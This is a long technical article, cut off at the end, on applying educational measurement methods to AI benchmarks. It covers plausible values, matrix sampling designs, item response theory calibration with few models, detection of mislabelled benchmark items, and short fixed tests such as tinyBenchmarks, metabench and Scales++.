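A survey needs to report gaps between groups correctly even when it has little data on each pupil. NAEP faced this problem in 1984, when some pupils received very few reading items. Its software could not estimate an ability for a pupil who got every item right, and leaving such pupils out would have biased the averages. The statistician Robert Mislevy noticed that NAEP could work with each pupil's range of likely abilities and did not need individual scores.

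The likelihood of each ability θ, given everything the survey knows about a pupil, is proportional to

(chance of the pupil's answers at θ) × (frequency of θ among pupils with the same background)

Background means answers to a questionnaire and facts such as the type of school. The survey draws several random values, usually five, from this distribution and calls them plausible values. To estimate a group's average or spread, an analyst calculates it once with each set of plausible values and then averages the results. The differences between the results also show how much uncertainty comes from the short test.

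Von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, explain the method with basketball. Players at school A make 50% of their free throws on average and players at school B make 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each school. If a player makes six of ten throws, the best estimate of their long-run success rate is 53% at school A and 67% at school B, because ten throws are weak evidence compared with the school's record.

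These best estimates vary less than the players' true rates. At school A, their standard deviation over many players would be 5.3 points instead of 10. Each estimate also has an uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Drawing a random value for each player adds the missing variation, since 5.3² + 8.5² is about 10². In a sample of 20 players from school A, the true rates had a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The standard deviation was 17.6 points for the observed percentages, 5.0 for the best estimates and 10.1 for the first set of plausible values.

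Using plausible values for the same simulated pupils with eight items each, von Davier and colleagues also recovered most of the gap, obtaining 1.35. Averaging each pupil's five values before the analysis would give the right group means but too little spread, because averaging removes the variation that the random draws added.

A plausible value would be a poor mark for an individual pupil, because two pupils with identical answers and backgrounds get different values by chance. The expected squared error of a single draw is twice that of the best estimate, because the draw adds randomness to the existing uncertainty. Jewsbury and colleagues add that it may be unfair to let background information affect an individual result. The same objection applies to AI models. If an evaluator used the developer's name as background, a new model from a company with strong earlier models would get a higher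 estimate than a newcomer's model with the same answers. Using the name could improve the estimate of each company's average, but it would be a bad basis for approving or rejecting one model.

### Ten models and 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator has ten models and a benchmark of 1,000 items. They shuffle the items into five blocks of 200 and give each model one of the ten booklets in the NCES design. Each model answers 400 items, so the evaluator collects 4,000 answers instead of 10,000. Assume that every model would score 70% on the full benchmark and that the results of any two models correlate at ρ = 0.5 across items. The formula for random subsets then gives each model's average on its 400 items a standard error, cσ, of 1.8 points.

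If all ten models answered the same random set of 400 items, the group mean would have a standard error of 1.8 × sqrt(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.3 points, mostly from the common shift.

The balanced booklets remove the common shift. Each model's result on an item is the sum of a part that all the models share, because the item is easy or hard, and a part specific to that model. Every block appears in four booklets, so the group mean counts each of the 1,000 items four times. Because the shared parts sum to zero over the whole benchmark, they cancel. The specific parts remain but are uncorrelated between models, so the standard error is cσ × sqrt((1 − ρ)/10), or 0.4 points. Each model would have to answer about 880 items from one shared random set to reach the same standard error.

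The booklets are worse than a shared set for comparing two models. The difference between two models has a standard error of 1.8 points on a shared set and 2.5 points on independently drawn sets. In the balanced design, 30 of the 45 pairs of booklets have one block in common, and the standard error for these pairs is 2.4 points. The other 15 pairs have no common block, and their standard error is 2.9 points. These pairs do worse than independent draws because any easy items in one booklet are missing from the other, which is then likely to be harder than average.

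The evaluator can correct for part of this by comparing the two blocks in each booklet, since the same model answered both. To estimate how much easier block A is than the average block, the evaluator takes the four models that answered it, subtracts each model's percentage on its other block from its percentage on A, adds up the four differences and divides by five. The divisor is five because the five blocks' deviations from their average easiness sum to zero. The evaluator then adjusts each model's score by subtracting the average of the estimates for its two blocks.

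| Standard error, in percentage points | One shared set | Independent sets | Balanced booklets | Balanced, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the ten models | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difference, one block in common | – | – | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Difference, no block in common | – | – | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Difference, other designs | 1.8 | 2.5 | – | – |

All four designs use 4,000 answers. The booklets are clearly best for the group mean, and the shared set is best for differences, even after the adjustment. The figures assume that the evaluator forms the blocks at random. If each block contained one subject, a model good at law would score higher if it got the law block, and the adjustment wouldn't remove that advantage. It is better to give every block the same mix of subjects.

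### How shared blocks put models on one scale

The adjustment assumes that an easy block raises every model's score by the same number of points. This works poorly when the models' scores differ a lot, because a model that already gets 95% right has little room to gain. An item response model handles this better because its curve flattens near 0% and 100%.

For example, suppose model 1 gets 80% on block A and 70% on block B, while model 2 gets 60% on B and 50% on C. Their raw averages are 75% and 55%. To keep the arithmetic short, use the Rasch model and assume that all items within a block are equally difficult. Ability minus difficulty is then ln(P/(1 − P)):

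1. On block B, the figure is 0.85 for model 1 and 0.41 for model 2, so model 1's ability is higher by 0.44.
2. Model 1's figure for A is 1.39, so A is easier than B by 0.54. Model 2's figure for C is 0, so C is harder than B by 0.41.
3. Model 2 should therefore get about 72% on A, and model 1 about 61% on C.
4. Over all three blocks, model 1 averages 70% and model 2 averages 61%.

So about half of the 20-point gap came from the blocks. The calculation works only because both models answered block B. If model 1 had answered A and B while model 2 answered C and D, the gap could have come from a stronger model or from easier blocks, and no item response model could separate the two explanations without more data.

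NAEP's early booklets had no shared items either, but large random groups of pupils answered them. Such groups have nearly the same average ability, so a lower score on one booklet is evidence that the booklet is harder. Evaluators who give each booklet to only one model can't rely on this, so they need shared blocks or items whose difficulty has already been estimated from other models' answers. The item response model estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the available answers, and the missing answers don't bias the estimates if the evaluator assigned the booklets at random. Later studies of AI benchmarks test how well this works on real tables with missing entries.

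### Averages over many models and verdicts on one

Educational statisticians developed matrix sampling to estimate averages over many test-takers. AI evaluators usually want to evaluate one model, and the design helps little with that. In the ten-model example, the standard error for a single model is 1.8 points, the same as for a plain random subset of 400 items. The adjustment lowers it to 1.5. Running just that model on all 1,000 items would require a quarter as many responses as the whole ten-model design and would eliminate the error from using a subset.

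Education researchers tried to estimate individual students' total scores from parts of a test. *Estimating Total Test Scores from Partial Scores in a Matrix Sampling Design* compared six ways to do this with 450 students and 60 arithmetic items. Three gave fairly good estimates, and the study recommended one that used correlations between overlapping parts of the test. AI evaluators attempt something similar when they predict a model's score on items it wasn't given.

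Tracking checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, is more like the school case. Suppose a developer gives the balanced booklets to successive groups of ten checkpoints, and the checkpoints' results correlate at 0.9. Each group's average score then has a standard error of 0.2 points, compared with 1.7 on a shared set. The difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.25 points with either design, so the booklets give a more accurate average for each group without making the comparison between groups less accurate.

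A shared set is still better for comparing two single checkpoints, for example to find when a skill dropped. The standard error of the difference is 0.8 points on a shared set and 2.3 to 3.2 points with booklets. Adjusting for block difficulty lowers the booklet figure to between 0.9 and 1.0 points, because it removes the error that the models have in common, which is nearly all of the error when models are this similar.

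Giving each model part of a benchmark is also suitable for judging items, provided there are enough models. A benchmark's maintainer may want to find items that are too easy or faulty, without needing a precise score for any model. In the five-block design, 40% of the models answer each item. Matching the 570 answers per item in the sparsest school simulation would take about 1,400 models, which is possible for a large public leaderboard. With ten models, each item gets four answers, and the standard error of its estimated pass rate can be 25 percentage points.

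Spreading answers widely can also help with a single model when its score is an average over many conditions. *BiAxisBias* (2026) measured bias in eight language models using 360 prompt templates and checked how well 200 recorded responses per model could reproduce the average over all the templates. When the 200 responses came from one template, the average error was 10.6 points. Drawing them at random from the whole table of responses reduced the error to 1.9 points, and the share of model pairs in the wrong order fell from 20.6% to 4.8%. As with pupils in Lord's comparison, further answers from the same template repeat its peculiarities.

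## Simulations and audits of fitted item properties

An item response model can put AI models on one scale even if they answered different items, as long as the estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination are roughly right. School surveys base those estimates on hundreds or thousands of pupils per item, but AI researchers usually have thousands of items and perhaps a hundred models.

### What a hundred models can reveal about an item

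Making a benchmark longer does little for the estimates of its existing items, because each item still gets only one answer from each model. In the best case, where we know every model's ability exactly, one answer carries a²P(1 − P) of information about the item's difficulty. This equals its information about the model's ability, because the chance of success depends on θ − b. Its information about discrimination, the steepness of the item's curve, is (θ − b)²P(1 − P). This is close to zero for models near the item's difficulty, so estimating discrimination requires models both above and below that difficulty.

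If abilities follow the standard normal distribution, each model's response to an item with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0 provides on average 0.40 units of information about difficulty and 0.093 about discrimination. With M models, the standard errors are therefore about 1.6/√M for difficulty and 3.3/√M for discrimination. They are larger for an item with b = 2, because few models are strong enough to pass it and because either high difficulty or low discrimination can explain the failures.

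| Models | Error in a, if b = 0 | Error in b, if b = 0 | Error in a, if b = 2 | Error in b, if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With 100 models, the estimated discrimination of the easier item could plausibly range from 0.86 to 2.14. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so the item could seem anywhere from a third as informative as it really is to twice as informative. Difficulty is much easier to estimate, at least for items of middling difficulty.

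Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found the same square-root pattern in simulations with 25 to 1,000 models. They point out that running a model again reduces the noise in its answers but does not add another test-taker. An evaluator can get more information from each model by recording the probability it assigns to the correct option instead of marking its choice right or wrong. In simulations that started with 100 models with marked answers, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with marked answers.

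The size of that gain depends on how steady the probabilities are, which the simulation fixed by assumption. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single probability to record. The two kinds of record are also not interchangeable, since in real data from 22 models with both, marked answers tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did.

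### Four ways to fit the items

In practice the abilities are unknown too, so researchers have to estimate both the abilities and the item properties from the same table of answers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods that recent benchmark studies use.

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids estimating each ability by assuming a distribution for all of them, usually the standard normal. It then looks for the item properties that make the whole response matrix most probable, averaged over that distribution. The usual algorithm dates from 1981:

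1. Guess a and b for every item.
2. Lay out a grid of possible abilities. For each model, calculate how probable each grid value is, given its answers, the current item properties and the assumed distribution.
3. For each item, add up these probabilities to get the expected number of models at each ability and the expected number of those that passed. A model that is 70% likely to be at θ = 1 and 30% likely to be at θ = 0.5 counts as 0.7 of a model at one value and 0.3 at the other. Fit a new a and b to these counts.
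4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Markov chain Monte Carlo uses a prior for every ability, difficulty and discrimination. The computer starts with a value for each and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the change makes the values more probable, given the answers and the priors, the computer accepts it. If the new values are only half as probable as the old ones, it accepts the change half the time. After many thousands of steps, the values it has visited form a sample of the plausible ones. Their average is the estimate, and their spread measures the uncertainty. The method is slow for large benchmarks, because one with 5,000 items has 10,000 difficulties and discriminations to explore.

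Variational inference replaces this long random walk with an approximation. It gives each unknown quantity a simple distribution, typically a normal curve with its own mean and spread. Calling this set of distributions q, the computer adjusts the means and spreads to maximise

(average log-probability of the answers under q) − (distance of q from the priors)

The method can work in small steps on a few answers at a time, so it can handle large matrices. But it treats every unknown separately, so it ignores correlations between errors, such as when a difficulty estimate is too high because the discrimination estimate is too low.

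The neural method in the comparison, pseudo-Siamese, uses two networks. One converts a model's identity into an ability, and the other converts an item's identity into its properties. An item response formula uses these outputs to calculate the model's chance of success on the item. Training adjusts both networks so that the predicted chances match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

### Where the methods break down

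Researchers know the true item properties only in simulations. Jiang and colleagues took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three item response models, and applied the four methods across 18,000 conditions. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Estimators that could handle the size could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution.

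Abilities in AI data are often not normally distributed. A public leaderboard may contain hundreds of modified versions of a few popular models, so their abilities fall in clusters. If the estimator assumes a normal distribution, this mismatch can distort the estimated difficulties and discriminations. The simulated answers followed an item response formula exactly, so these failures come from estimation alone. Real models' answers also deviate from the formula, which adds further error.

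Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, compared fitting methods on real answers from 2,211 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even with this many models, the standard program for marginal maximum likelihood, mirt, worked on benchmarks of 541 and 756 items but did not converge on any of the four with more than 1,000. Qu and colleagues attribute this to badly conditioned data, such as items that nearly every model passes or fails. Their own method estimates abilities and item properties together by solving a series of least-squares problems, and it was at least 41 times as fast as the quickest alternative.

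The evidence on the accuracy of variational inference is conflicting. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020) found in *Variational Item Response Theory* that it matched the accuracy of Markov chain Monte Carlo and ran orders of magnitude faster. But in Qu and colleagues' simulations, the variational program py-irt was substantially less accurate than the other methods, and they left it out of their tests on real benchmarks. Accuracy may depend on the program and the shape of the data, so a good result on human tests is weak evidence for benchmarks with many more items than models.

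Neural estimators will produce values for almost any table of answers. The developers of the pseudo-Siamese method applied it to 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items, using the answers of only 12 language models. They reported varied shortcomings in how well the benchmarks measure ability, and used the fitted values to build smaller benchmarks that agreed better with human preferences. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form at most 4,096 patterns, so on average at least ten items share each pattern, and nothing in the answers justifies assigning different properties to items with the same pattern. Conclusions about a whole benchmark can still hold, because errors partly average out over thousands of items, but the fitted values of a single item are much less trustworthy.

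### Regularisation with 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger analysis of safety benchmarks. Two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to up to 192 chat models, from small open models to commercial ones. They counted an answer as correct if it was what the benchmark rewards. On AdvBench and HarmBench that means refusing a harmful request, on OR-Bench-Hard it means answering a harmless request that only looks harmful, and on TruthfulQA it means telling the truth. They removed items without valid answers and items on which every model behaved alike, which left 5,067.

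They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark by marginal maximum likelihood and found that the plain version was usually unstable. For example, if the 60 weakest models all fail an item and all the others pass it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate of discrimination is infinite. The item may discriminate very well, or the split may be partly luck, which is more likely with fewer models.

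They address this with regularisation, using one prior that makes extreme discriminations less likely and another that does the same for extreme curve positions. To test it, they split the models at random into two halves and fitted the items separately in each. They then picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how discriminating those items were in the other. Averaged over ten splits, the chosen items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without regularisation, and 68% and 76% with it.

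Some loss is inevitable when we pick the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose all 520 AdvBench items had a true discrimination of 1.5 and each half contained 96 models. With the standard errors above, the top 25 items in one half would appear to average about 2.2, then fall back to 1.5 in the other. The original figures of 28% and 38% are much worse than that because some estimates had diverged towards infinity. The improvement shows that regularisation controls the worst errors, but it does not by itself show that the chosen items are better than the rest, since in this example all items are equally good.

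A procedure that builds a shortened test by searching thousands of items for the highest information will favour items with overestimated discriminations, and will therefore overstate the test's precision. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then used their regularised values to build fixed and adaptive tests and to detect models that misbehave on a test.

### Is discrimination worth estimating?

The Rasch model avoids the difficulty of estimating discrimination by giving every item the same value, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject it for safety benchmarks. Fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and a statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all of them.

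However, two standard criteria for choosing between item response models disagree. Both subtract a penalty for each additional parameter from the improvement in fit, but the size of the penalty differs. On AdvBench, letting discrimination vary adds roughly 520 parameters and improves the fit by about 2,050 points (twice the gain in log-likelihood). The Akaike criterion subtracts 2 points per parameter and favors the two-parameter model by 1,005 points. The Bayesian criterion subtracts the logarithm of the number of AI models for each parameter, about 5.1 points here, and favors the Rasch model by 632 points. It favored the Rasch model on seven of the eight benchmarks.

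More complicated versions did worse. Adding a guessing floor improved the Akaike criterion only on HarmBench, where lenient marking of some items may give even weak models a chance of passing. Adding a ceiling as well never helped, and on several benchmarks the resulting model fit worse than the simpler model it contains. Since the larger model can always fit at least as well as the simpler one, the program must have failed to find the best parameter values.

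Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, chose the Rasch model. With 172 language models and 22 datasets, they found that neither the two-parameter nor the three-parameter version predicted held-out answers better, and they suggested that they had too few models to estimate the additional item properties. This is compatible with the safety results, because items can differ in discrimination even when the estimates of those differences are too noisy to improve predictions. An evaluator with a hundred models should therefore compare the Rasch and two-parameter models on held-out models, and use the Rasch model if the two-parameter version does no better.

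Discrimination also depends on who takes the test. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each subject of MMLU separately, mostly with option probabilities from about 6,500 leaderboard entries. The average discrimination was 3.3 in high-school government and politics, in the units used here, but only 0.27 in high-school mathematics. In mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a discrimination of zero, meaning that better models were no more likely to get them right. The models had to choose an option without any working, and many were probably guessing on hard mathematics questions. The same items may discriminate well between models that can reason first. A discrimination of zero is therefore a reason to leave an item out for the models that answered without working, but it doesn't show that the question is bad.

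### Predicting difficulty from the question's text

Ordinary calibration requires answers from many models for every new question. Truong and colleagues' alternative, amortised calibration, estimates difficulty from the text of the question:

1. Put a short description of the dataset in front of each question, and use the language model Llama-3-8B to convert the text into a list of 4,096 numbers.
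2. Replace the separate difficulty of each item with a weighted sum of those numbers.
3. Choose the weights that best explain the recorded answers, using the same alternating algorithm as in marginal maximum likelihood.
4. Apply the weights to a new question to predict its difficulty, without asking any model to answer it.

The number of weights stays the same however many questions there are. One list of 4,096 weights replaces a separate difficulty for each of the 217,268 questions in their study.

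They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ordinary calibration with one ability per model reached 0.85 on the data used for fitting and 0.83 on held-out answers, averaged across datasets. Amortised calibration came close to the ordinary method on both, and using a different language model for the text in step 1 did not change the conclusion. Much of the predictive power came from differences in question difficulty rather than model ability.

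They also estimated an AI model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its answers to another 50. The Rasch model had an AUC of 0.78, while the average score had 0.5. The gap exaggerates the Rasch model's advantage. The average score assigns the same probability to all 50 questions, so it can't rank them and its AUC has to be 0.5, even if it is an excellent estimate of the AI model's overall score. Their test with deliberately hard and easy subsets of 100 questions is fairer. The Rasch estimates matched the ability measured on the whole dataset, while the average scores were often far from it.

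Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty. On test requests, the requested and predicted difficulties differed by only 0.15 on average, but the predictions came from the same predictor that had guided the training. Their better evidence comes from real answers that 35 models gave to the original questions of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and to 2,000 generated ones. For the eight models held out of calibration, abilities estimated from the original and generated questions correlated at 0.81. That correlation is fairly strong, but eight models are few, and they could still rank differently on the two sets of questions.

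### Using the response matrix to find faulty items

If a question has a wrong answer key, strong models may be less likely than weak ones to be marked correct on it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to look for wrong keys among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They excluded models whose results nearly duplicated another model's.

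They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted two versions of the four-parameter curve to every usable item. One version sets the ceiling at 1, so very able models almost always agree with the answer key, and the other sets it at 0, so agreement falls toward zero as ability rises. They flagged an item if the second version made the recorded answers more probable. They fixed the ceiling at these two values because estimates of it were unstable.

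The procedure flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (with no single defensible answer), compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those not judged subjective were mislabelled. The procedure found a little more than half of all the mislabelled or subjective items, flagging about 710 and missing about 550.

These percentages rest mainly on the judgement of another language model, GPT-5.4, which compared the arguments of several strong models and then decided whether each label was correct. Land and Bikel reviewed only the top flagged items by hand. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes judged an official answer correct when they considered it subjective. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items. But if all strong models share a misconception, both the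 procedure and GPT-5.4 could classify a correct label as an error.

Some faults were obvious. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the official answer said women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected answer gave sensible advice about titles and punctuality. Other labels came from mechanical rules, such as preferring a forced, very short answer to a detailed one with a small error. Several benchmarks had copied faulty items from earlier benchmarks without checking them.

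A much simpler method does nearly as well. If we rank items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, 91.5% of the top 200 are mislabelled, compared with 95%. Land and Bikel also repeated the search with fewer models and looked at the 100 most suspicious items:

| Models used | Mislabelled, by comparing curves | Mislabelled, by the ten strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
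| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With seven models, the simple method counts disagreement among all of them. Finding bad labels therefore takes far fewer models than estimating discrimination precisely, since an inverted pattern is easy to see even when the exact shape of the curve is unclear.

In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) look for bad items without using item response curves. For each pair of items, they measure how well a result on one predicts a result on the other, with the constraint that a better result on the first can never lower the prediction for the second. An item that rarely predicts success on others gets a low average and is reviewed first. They tested the measure against lists of faulty items compiled by other researchers for GSM8K, MMLU and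 a high-school mathematics set. It ranked bad items above good ones at least as well as the fitted discriminations did, and it still worked well with few models and many items.

Both methods flag items for people to check. A correct but difficult question can show the same pattern if weak models guess at random and stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Deleting flagged items automatically would remove some of the most useful questions for testing strong models.

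### One ability or several

Accurate estimates of item difficulty and discrimination are of limited use if a single ability per AI model cannot explain the answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* states that Rasch and two-parameter models, which assume a single ability, fit AI benchmark data well. When Truong and colleagues gave each AI model a separate ability for every dataset, the AUC on held-out answers rose only from 0.83 to 0.87. But the average gain can be small even when assuming a single ability causes large errors on a benchmark that differs from the rest.

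Safety benchmarks differ from one another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models with complete results, separately for each of their eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

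HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and model abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can improve on the first two and get worse on the third just by refusing more often, so averaging all three partly cancels what they measure. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging the eight benchmarks raised the correlation between rankings based on 25 random items and full rankings from 0.65 to 0.82.

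The evidence against a single ability is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted several abilities directly to the item answers, the two-ability model scored best on the Bayesian criterion. Predictions for held-out models improved a great deal with a second ability, less than half as much with a third, and only slightly with a fourth. They conclude that there are at least two abilities and use the third to describe the remaining structure.

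Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies a similar idea to a wider mix of tests. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. In its item response model, each model has several abilities and each item has a separate discrimination for each of them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here d sets how easy the item is and is unrelated to the ceiling in the four-parameter model. The researchers did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which they identified as general reasoning and safety.

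The benchmarks' labels did not always match what their scores reflected. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and is often grouped with safety benchmarks. Ai2 counts failing or refusing to provide this knowledge as the desired result. Scored that way, WMDP correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and had no significant correlation with safety. The models that score well on it are mostly weaker reasoners, which know less. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning, so a model may score badly on it because it misunderstands the questions.

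With two abilities per model, BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% when assuming that a model does equally well on every question of a benchmark. However, the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on randomly held-out items. All the models in the analysis came out by March 2025. Ai2 also warns that another selection of benchmarks could produce different abilities. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, which gave the program plenty of data to find a safety ability.

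## Short fixed tests checked against recorded results

Item properties estimated from a hundred models are noisy, but a short test built from them could still predict full-benchmark scores well. Researchers can check this without running any models, because public leaderboards already contain thousands of models' answers to full benchmarks. The researchers hide most of a model's recorded answers, estimate its full-benchmark score from the rest, and compare the estimate with the real score.

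### Replaying recorded answers

The experiment has four steps:

1. Divide the models into calibration models and new models.
2. Use the calibration models' complete rows of the response matrix to choose a fixed subset of items. Some methods also use these rows to learn how to turn answers on the subset into a score.
3. For each new model, look only at its recorded answers to the chosen items and estimate its full-benchmark score.
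4. Average the estimation errors over the new models.

Maia Polo and colleagues did this with 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using three quarters of them for calibration. They split the models once at random and once by date, treating the most recent models as new. The random split is the easier test because a "new" model is then often closely related to some of the calibration models.

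Replay also leaves out some of the run-to-run variation, because the answers on the subset come from the same run as the full score. This hardly matters with 100 items out of 14,042. But if the subset is half the benchmark, half of the answers that determine the full score were also used to produce the estimate, so the error looks smaller than it would in a fresh run.

### Anchor points

If the same models pass and fail two items, running both tells us little more than running one. In 2023 Vivek and colleagues proposed grouping such items and keeping one representative of each group, which they called an anchor point. They grouped items by how confident models were in the correct answer. Maia Polo and colleagues adapted the method to benchmarks where only the marks are available:

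1. Describe each item by its column in the response matrix, which lists the calibration models' results on it.
2. Sort the items into as many clusters as the short test will have items. The usual algorithm, k-means, alternates between assigning each item to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its items.
3. Keep the item closest to each centre.
4. Average a new model's results on these items, weighting each by the share of the benchmark's items in its cluster.

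Suppose three clusters contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the items. A model that passes only the representatives of the largest and smallest clusters gets an estimated score of 70%.

The estimate is accurate only if new models fail in the same patterns as old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on MMLU with 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, which tend to be strong in some subjects and weak in others. Estimates from anchor points were noticeably less accurate for these models than for ordinary ones, while estimates from clusters based on fitted item properties were only slightly less accurate.

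### tinyBenchmarks and its two estimators

Those clusters come from tinyBenchmarks, the method that made short fixed tests popular in 2024. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted an item response model with several abilities, of the same form as BenchMIRT. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted held-out answers. They then clustered the items by their fitted properties instead of the raw results, and again kept the item closest to each centre.

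The answers used to estimate a new model's abilities can come from several benchmarks at once, so results on HellaSwag help to predict results on MMLU. If the benchmark has N items, Y is the model's result on an answered item and P is its predicted chance of success on an unanswered one, the p-IRT estimate ("performance IRT") is

(1/N) × (sum of Y over answered items + sum of P over unanswered items)

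With 100 of MMLU's 14,042 items, the observed answers make up only 0.7% of this estimate and the rest is prediction. If the item response model is wrong in some systematic way, the estimate will be wrong too, and answering more items won't fix it until they become a large part of the benchmark. The formula also ignores the cluster weights. For both reasons Maia Polo and colleagues blend it with the weighted average of the observed answers, and call the result gp-IRT ("generalised p-IRT"):

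λ × (weighted average of observed answers) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT estimate)

To choose λ, they assume that the observed average has variance v and no bias, and that the p-IRT estimate has bias b and no variance. The expected squared error is then λ²v + (1 − λ)²b², which is lowest at

λ = b²/(v + b²)

For n random items, v is σ²/n, where σ² is the average variance of the calibration models' results. For clustered items, they divide this by four, assuming that clustering halves the standard error. To estimate b, they fit the item properties on some of the calibration models, estimate the other models' abilities from half of the items, and measure the error in the predicted scores on the other half.

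For a model that scores 70%, with 100 clustered items and a bias of two points, the observed average has a standard error of 2.3 points and λ is 0.43. The blend has a typical error of 1.5 points, which is better than either estimate alone. With 1,000 items, λ rises to 0.88, so the blend relies mostly on the observed answers. One weakness is that b is an average over old models, so the formula gives a new model the same λ even if the item response model predicts its answers very badly.

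In the replay experiments, tinyBenchmarks had an average error of about two points with 100 items per benchmark, both for random splits and for the most recent models. On MMLU with a random split, the error stayed below four points for all but one of 99 new models. A hundred random items would give an average error of about 3.7 points for a model that scores 70%, and matching tinyBenchmarks would take around 330. The blend also helped when the items were drawn at random, so part of the gain came from better use of the answers rather than better items.

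### metabench: 739 items out of 28,632

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, had far more data. They collected the answers of 6,875 models, 5,055 of which had results on all six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They cut the benchmarks from 28,632 items to 739, or 2.6%:

1. Remove items that more than 95% of the models pass, items with almost no variation, and items whose results barely correlate with the total score.
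2. For each benchmark, draw 10,000 random subsets of 350 items. Fit a curve that converts a model's average on the subset into its full score, and keep the subset whose curve predicts best for a separate group of models.
3. Fit two-, three- and four-parameter item response models to the remaining items.
4. Divide the range of abilities into intervals, and in each interval keep the item that carries the most information there.
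5. Estimate a new model's ability on each of the six benchmarks, and convert all six abilities together into predicted scores.

The average error was 1.1 points for a single benchmark and 0.6 for the mean of all six. Kipnis and colleagues also compared their selection with 10,000 random subsets of the same size, again using a fitted curve to convert each subset's average into a score. When predictions used only a benchmark's own items, the 58 selected for HellaSwag and the 102 for MMLU beat every random subset, but the 136 for TruthfulQA beat only 55% of them. Predictions using all six abilities beat at least 99.6% of the random subsets on every benchmark, but that comparison is uneven because each prediction draws on all 739 answers. The fairest comparison is for the mean of the six benchmarks, where both sides use 739 items and the root-mean-square error was 0.81 points for the selected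 items and 0.92 for the best random subset.

The random subsets did well here too. With 200 items or fewer per benchmark, half of them had a root-mean-square error below 3.5 points. The fitted curve explains much of this, because it is based on results from thousands of old models and corrects for a subset being easier or harder than the whole benchmark. Choosing items carefully therefore matters less when so many complete results are available. However, few benchmarks have results from 5,000 models, and the random split again puts closely related models on both sides.

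### Scales++: choosing items by the demands they make

A new benchmark has no past results, so *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chooses items by their content. The language model GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 mental demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social sciences. A standard algorithm reduces the 16 ratings to three numbers per item, and k-means clusters the items as before.

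The score again blends two estimates. The first is the weighted average over the cluster representatives. For the second, Bean and colleagues fit 16 curves to the new model's own answers, each showing how the model's chance of success falls as one demand rises. They add an artificial failure at a demand of 20, far above the real scale, so that the curves slope downwards. They predict the result on an unanswered item by averaging the 16 curves.

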